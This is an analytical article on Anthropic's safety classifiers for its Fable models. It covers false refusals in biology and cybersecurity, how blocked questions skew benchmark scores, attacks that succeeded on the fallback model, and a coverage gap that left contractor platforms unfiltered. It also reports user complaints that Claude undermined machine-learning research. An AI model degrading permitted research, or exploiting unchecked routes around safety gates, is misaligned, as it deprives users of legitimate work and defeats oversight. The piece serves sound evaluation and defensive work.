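The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many more, so readers can't judge whether the change was worth making. The launch figure of 95% doesn't help because it describes the gate before the change. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but the announcement includes no figures from those tests.

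### The August biology update

In August, Anthropic narrowed its near-total block on biology. It rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The model could now help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

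Most developers would barely have noticed the change. Anthropic expected total fallbacks to fall by 67% on Claude.ai but by only 7% on its developer platform. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on both and other kinds stayed the same, dividing the total fall by 85% gives biology's share of fallbacks before the update:

| | Claude.ai | Developer platform |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fall in all fallbacks | 67% | 7% |
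| Biology's share before the update | 79% | 8% |
| Fallbacks left for every 100 before | 33 | 93 |
| Of these, about biology | 12 | 1 |

The shares are rough, because the 85% covers all of Anthropic's products and the fall may have been larger on some than on others. Still, biology clearly caused most of the fallbacks on Claude.ai and few on the developer platform. Cybersecurity probably caused most of the rest on the developer platform, since many developers use it to write software.

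Anthropic published much less about detection. It said that it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use biology, but gave no rate. An 85% fall in fallbacks could come from a much better classifier or from one that had simply become more lenient. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 biology fallbacks a day, 200 of them for harmful requests:

| | Biology fallbacks | Harmful requests among them | Precision |
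|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| After, if the classifier is better at spotting harm | 1,500 | 195 | 13% |
| After, if it drops flags at random | 1,500 | 30 | 2% |

Anthropic could have made the same announcement about fallbacks after either update. It says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which is plausible given the work it describes. Anthropic could have shown this by running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful prompts and publishing both detection rates.

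### Fable 5.1 and later changes

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biology safeguards. Its cybersecurity safeguards block fewer harmless sessions than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic compares them with Fable 5's safeguards at launch, before the July classifier added false alarms in coding, so the improvement over the July version was probably larger.

Some of the improvement may come from a change in policy. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, so it now allows requests that the old rules would have blocked. Anthropic said only one thing about attacks, which is that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

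Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so comparing their scores is a kind of ablation of the gate. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards firing on unrelated tasks. The gap measures false refusals by the work they prevent, which may matter more to a customer than the number of flags.

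paddo also points out that, in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A test that counted every fallback as a blocked attack would have missed these successes.

Fable 5.2 was out by 11 November, when *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed its system card. As of December, Anthropic still tells users of all three Fable models to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, and doesn't recommend the models for professional biology. Its list of restricted subjects also includes a narrow set of tasks in developing large language models, which the launch announcement didn't mention. Any change in the total fallback rate since June would therefore partly reflect the wider coverage.

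Some restrictions don't cause fallbacks. In November, users complained that Claude was undermining their machine learning research. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, quotes the developer Pietro Schirano, who had built a tool to send such work to other companies' models. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic doesn't degrade answers about AI research while the model is in use, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training. A model with weaker skills gives worse answers without triggering a classifier, so fallback rates don't measure the loss.

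### What outsiders measured

In June, an anonymous tester sent Fable 5 the first 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a public set of exam questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gives these results:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
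| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable 5's gate blocked 43 of them (36%), including one about natural selection in giraffes. The rate was 72% on the four subjects in biology, chemistry and medicine and zero on the other four, so the overall figure depends almost entirely on the tester's choice of subjects. These results are consistent with Anthropic's report that fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback, because most sessions aren't about biology.

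The tester calls all 43 blocks false positives, but many were not by the strict standard, because Anthropic's announced policy was to send most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. A student who wanted homework help would still reasonably call those blocks mistakes.

The computer security result rests on only 15 questions, so the true rate could be as high as 18%. The questions also tested knowledge rather than having the model carry out tasks. In Anthropic's launch tests, which used offensive hacking tasks, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. A gate that allows exam questions about security may still block much of a security engineer's work.

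A block can also affect more than one request. In the command-line tool the tester used, each block appeared as an error instead of a fallback. If one of several cooperating AI agents receives such an error, the whole job may stop.

Among the evaluators who had to decide how to score blocked questions was Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It let Opus 4.8 answer them. According to *Behold Mythos!*, this put Fable 5 four points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the company's index. Suppose that Fable 5 would score 65% on a test without its gate, Opus 4.8 scores 60%, and the gate blocks a fifth of the questions, which are as hard as the rest:

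| How the evaluator treats blocked questions | Fable 5's score |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 65% |
| Uses the fallback model's answers | 64% |
| Counts them as wrong | 52% |

Fable 5 beats Opus 4.8 in the first two rows and loses clearly in the third. The second row is the best guide for someone whose product uses fallback, and the third for someone whose software treats a block as a failure. Evaluators should publish the share of blocked questions with the score so readers can work out the other rows.

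*Claude's Benchmark Problems* warns that a score taken with the classifiers on can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them. The anonymous tester gives the same warning about the 120 questions. Running the same questions regularly would create a public record of how the gate changes.

### Was the wide margin worth it?

Anthropic blocked so much mainly because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. The company also points out that harmful and beneficial research can look alike. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and someone planning an attack could claim to be doing the same.

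A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attack that gets only slightly past the gate gets answers only to requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic says this happened with the technique that Amazon reported.

These are good reasons to block virology, but they don't justify blocking a school question about giraffes. A classifier that ranks requests by risk should block virology more often than high-school biology. In the June test it blocked high-school biology more often, 15 to 11, although a gap of that size could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.10). The classifier seems to have blocked requests more for their subject than for their danger. This made school biology unusable on Fable 5 and probably added little safety.

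The August update supports this criticism if detection did not fall much. Anthropic would then have removed 85% of biology fallbacks with little loss of safety, which would mean that most of the original refusals added little protection. If detection fell substantially, the original margin gave more protection than its critics thought. The missing detection rate would help show which is true.

### Traffic that never reached the gate

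The rates in this section describe only traffic that the gate checked. If a gate catches 95% of the attacks it checks but runs on 90% of traffic, it stops at most 85.5% of attacks when they are spread evenly across traffic. An attacker who finds the unprotected route avoids the gate entirely. This gap doesn't show up as false refusals, because the gate can't refuse requests it doesn't check.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges without these classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

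The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so none of the traffic reached Anthropic's usual reviews. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even an attacker with basic technical skills. Better classifiers would not have helped, and none of the tests described in earlier sections would have found the gap.

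Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during this period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. According to Constantin, 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. This is reassuring if Sonnet 5 missed few harmful transcripts. Dividing 1,197 by 133 million would not give a meaningful rate, because a transcript may contain many exchanges.

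Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is that similar gaps may exist elsewhere. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had found a route around them instead of a jailbreak. The same risk report describes contractors who obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to another model, Mythos Preview.

Operators can measure coverage by comparing, for each route, the number of requests that reach the model with the number the gate scores. The two counts should come from separate systems, so that one setting can't turn off both. Staff can also check that the gate blocks harmful prompts by regularly sending test prompts through every route, including those for contractors and employees.

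Having no flags at all is another warning sign. If a gate normally flags 0.05% of exchanges, the chance of no flags in 10,000 independent exchanges is less than 1%. Contractors' conversations aren't typical traffic, but at that rate 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 flags.
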